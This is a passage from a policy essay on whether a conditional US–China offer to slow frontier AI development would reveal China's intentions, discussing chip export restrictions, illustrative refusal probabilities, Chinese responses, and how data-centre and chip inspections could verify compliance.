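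Opponents say that the United States would lose more than it learned. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that China already leads in open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and that Amodei's tests and inspections would hold back their American competitors. He says that Qwen, a Chinese model, was downloaded three billion times in six months. Bessent said in November that keeping the technological lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

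These are objections to slowing down, and a conditional offer wouldn't slow the United States until China had accepted it and begun to comply. But if China accepted, the United States would have to honour terms that it might have proposed mainly to learn from China's answer. China might also accept in bad faith and let its companies continue in secret, unless the United States could verify that they had slowed down.

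The American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China affect how much a Chinese refusal would reveal. Bessent said that the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy was the H200, which is in the company's second tier. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. If the United States proposed a limit on new computing power while keeping those restrictions, even a cautious China might conclude that the purpose was to make the American lead permanent.

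Suppose American officials start with a 60 percent estimate that China is racing, and consider two offers. The first leaves all the chip restrictions in place and demands wide access for American inspectors. The second eases some restrictions once China has complied for a time, and relies on narrower inspections. With invented refusal rates, the answers would change the estimate like this:

| | Restrictions stay | Restrictions ease with compliance |
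|---|---|---|
| Racing China refuses | 90% | 75% |
| Cautious China refuses | 80% | 20% |
| Chance that China is racing, after a refusal | 63% | 85% |
| Chance that China is racing, after an acceptance | 43% | 32% |

If China refused the first offer, the United States would barely change its estimate of China's intentions, so the argument that even a refusal would be informative hardly applies. The argument is good for the second offer, but that offer includes a concession that opponents particularly dislike. The United States can't learn much from China's answer unless it offers terms that a cautious China would probably accept.

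Chinese statements give some idea of what those terms would be. In Washington in September, Xi told Trump that the two countries should each use their strengths instead of guarding against each other, and should jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Sputnik, 2026, in Chinese). The first point was probably a complaint about the chip restrictions. At the New York dinner in November where Bessent also spoke, China's ambassador, Xie Feng, called for cooperation in technology as well as trade, and for careful management of differences, according to the summary in Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). Neither man offered to limit China's AI development, although no American official seems to have asked for that in public.

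Five researchers in Shanghai were more direct in Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), which examined Anthropic's call in June for the option of a pause. They pointed out that Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares three days earlier, and that its models serve American intelligence agencies. They feared that a pause relying on companies' agreement would become "a rhetorical tool in state competition", and wrote that no state was inclined to restrict its own capabilities voluntarily. They also noted that the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreigners' access to its two newest models eight days after the call.

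These researchers don't speak for the Chinese government, and they were judging a company's proposal. An offer from the American government would avoid some of their objections, since it wouldn't depend on companies agreeing among themselves and couldn't be a way to sell Anthropic's shares. But their claim that no major state will restrict itself would still apply. If they are right, a refusal would show that China was behaving as they expect the United States to behave too.

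### What inspectors could check

Continuations bases its plan for checking a slowdown on the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons:

1. Each country declares its large data centres. Satellites can check the list, because sites that use a gigawatt or more need conspicuous power supplies and give off a lot of heat.
2. Inspectors keep accounts of processors and memory chips, as they do of nuclear material. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, so there are few places to start counting.
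3. Inspectors visit the declared sites, and can demand access at short notice if they suspect cheating.

The Fudan researchers are more pessimistic. They argue that developers can train models secretly in private data centres, that outsiders can't see improvements in algorithms, and that no independent body exists yet to check compliance. Anthropic itself said that AI would be harder to verify than nuclear weapons. But the two sides are partly discussing different limits. A halt to all frontier research would be very hard to check, whereas a limit on the largest data centres can be checked just by counting big buildings and the chips inside them.

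That count could miss a small secret site. If each chip needs roughly 2 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, a one-gigawatt site runs 500,000 chips. A secret site with 20,000 chips would need only 40 megawatts, about as much as many ordinary data centres, and inspectors couldn't tell them apart by satellite. Chip accounts would help. If factories had delivered two million chips and inspectors could find all but 20,000, they would know that one percent was missing and could start asking where it was. The accounts would have to cover Chinese factories too, since Bessent says China is ordering few H200s as it tries to build up its own supply.

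A limit on electricity also loosens over time. If a new generation of chips does twice as much work per watt, a country can double its computing power without exceeding the limit. Bessent thinks that Chinese chips are probably many years behind, so China may have more room to improve. American negotiators might therefore prefer a limit on computing power, which would preserve their lead, while Chinese negotiators might prefer a limit on electricity. Japan bargained over its ratio of battleships in 1921 for similar reasons. If China rejected one measure but proposed the other, that would be better evidence of its willingness to accept a limit than if it rejected both.

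Counting chips also doesn't show what the chips are doing. To learn whether a site was training a new model or answering customers' questions, inspectors would need records from inside the computers, or devices that measured the traffic between chips. Such devices might distinguish training from answering questions without copying the model, like the X-ray machine at the Soviet missile factory. But a country would have to trust that the devices did nothing else, and no two rival states have tried them on each other's data centres.

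What a refusal would mean therefore depends on which check the country refused:

| Check | Innocent reason to refuse | Refusal as evidence of racing |
|---|---|---|
| Declaring large data centres | Few, since satellites can already find most of them | Fairly strong |
| Accounting for chips | China would reveal how well the American restrictions were working | Moderate while the restrictions stay, stronger if they end |
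| Visits to sites | Inspectors might learn how to attack or spy on them | Weak |
| Records of what the chips do | Inspectors might learn how to copy a model, or what the armed forces use it for | Very weak |

The first two ratings assume that the two sides have agreed on a fair limit. If China thought the limit was unfair, it might refuse to declare anything, and its refusal would again be poor evidence that it was racing.

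The United States would have many of the same reasons to refuse visits. The Fudan researchers note that in May 2026 the US Defense Department reached agreements with eight technology companies to use their AI on classified networks. If the same companies' data centres serve both the armed forces and the public, American officials may not want Chinese inspectors inside them. Before offering China a deal that depended on visits, the United States could ask its military and intelligence agencies which American sites they would open, to avoid repeating its mistake in the missile talks of the 1980s. If they would open none, a Chinese refusal would show only that China had the same worry.

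Both sides could avoid much of this difficulty by starting with a limit that satellites can check, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with missile silos in 1972. A limit on new data centres above one gigawatt would leave many smaller ones untouched and wouldn't stop better algorithms. But it would need no inspectors, so China couldn't object that they would steal its secrets. If the United States also eased its chip restrictions, China would lose its two best innocent reasons for refusing.
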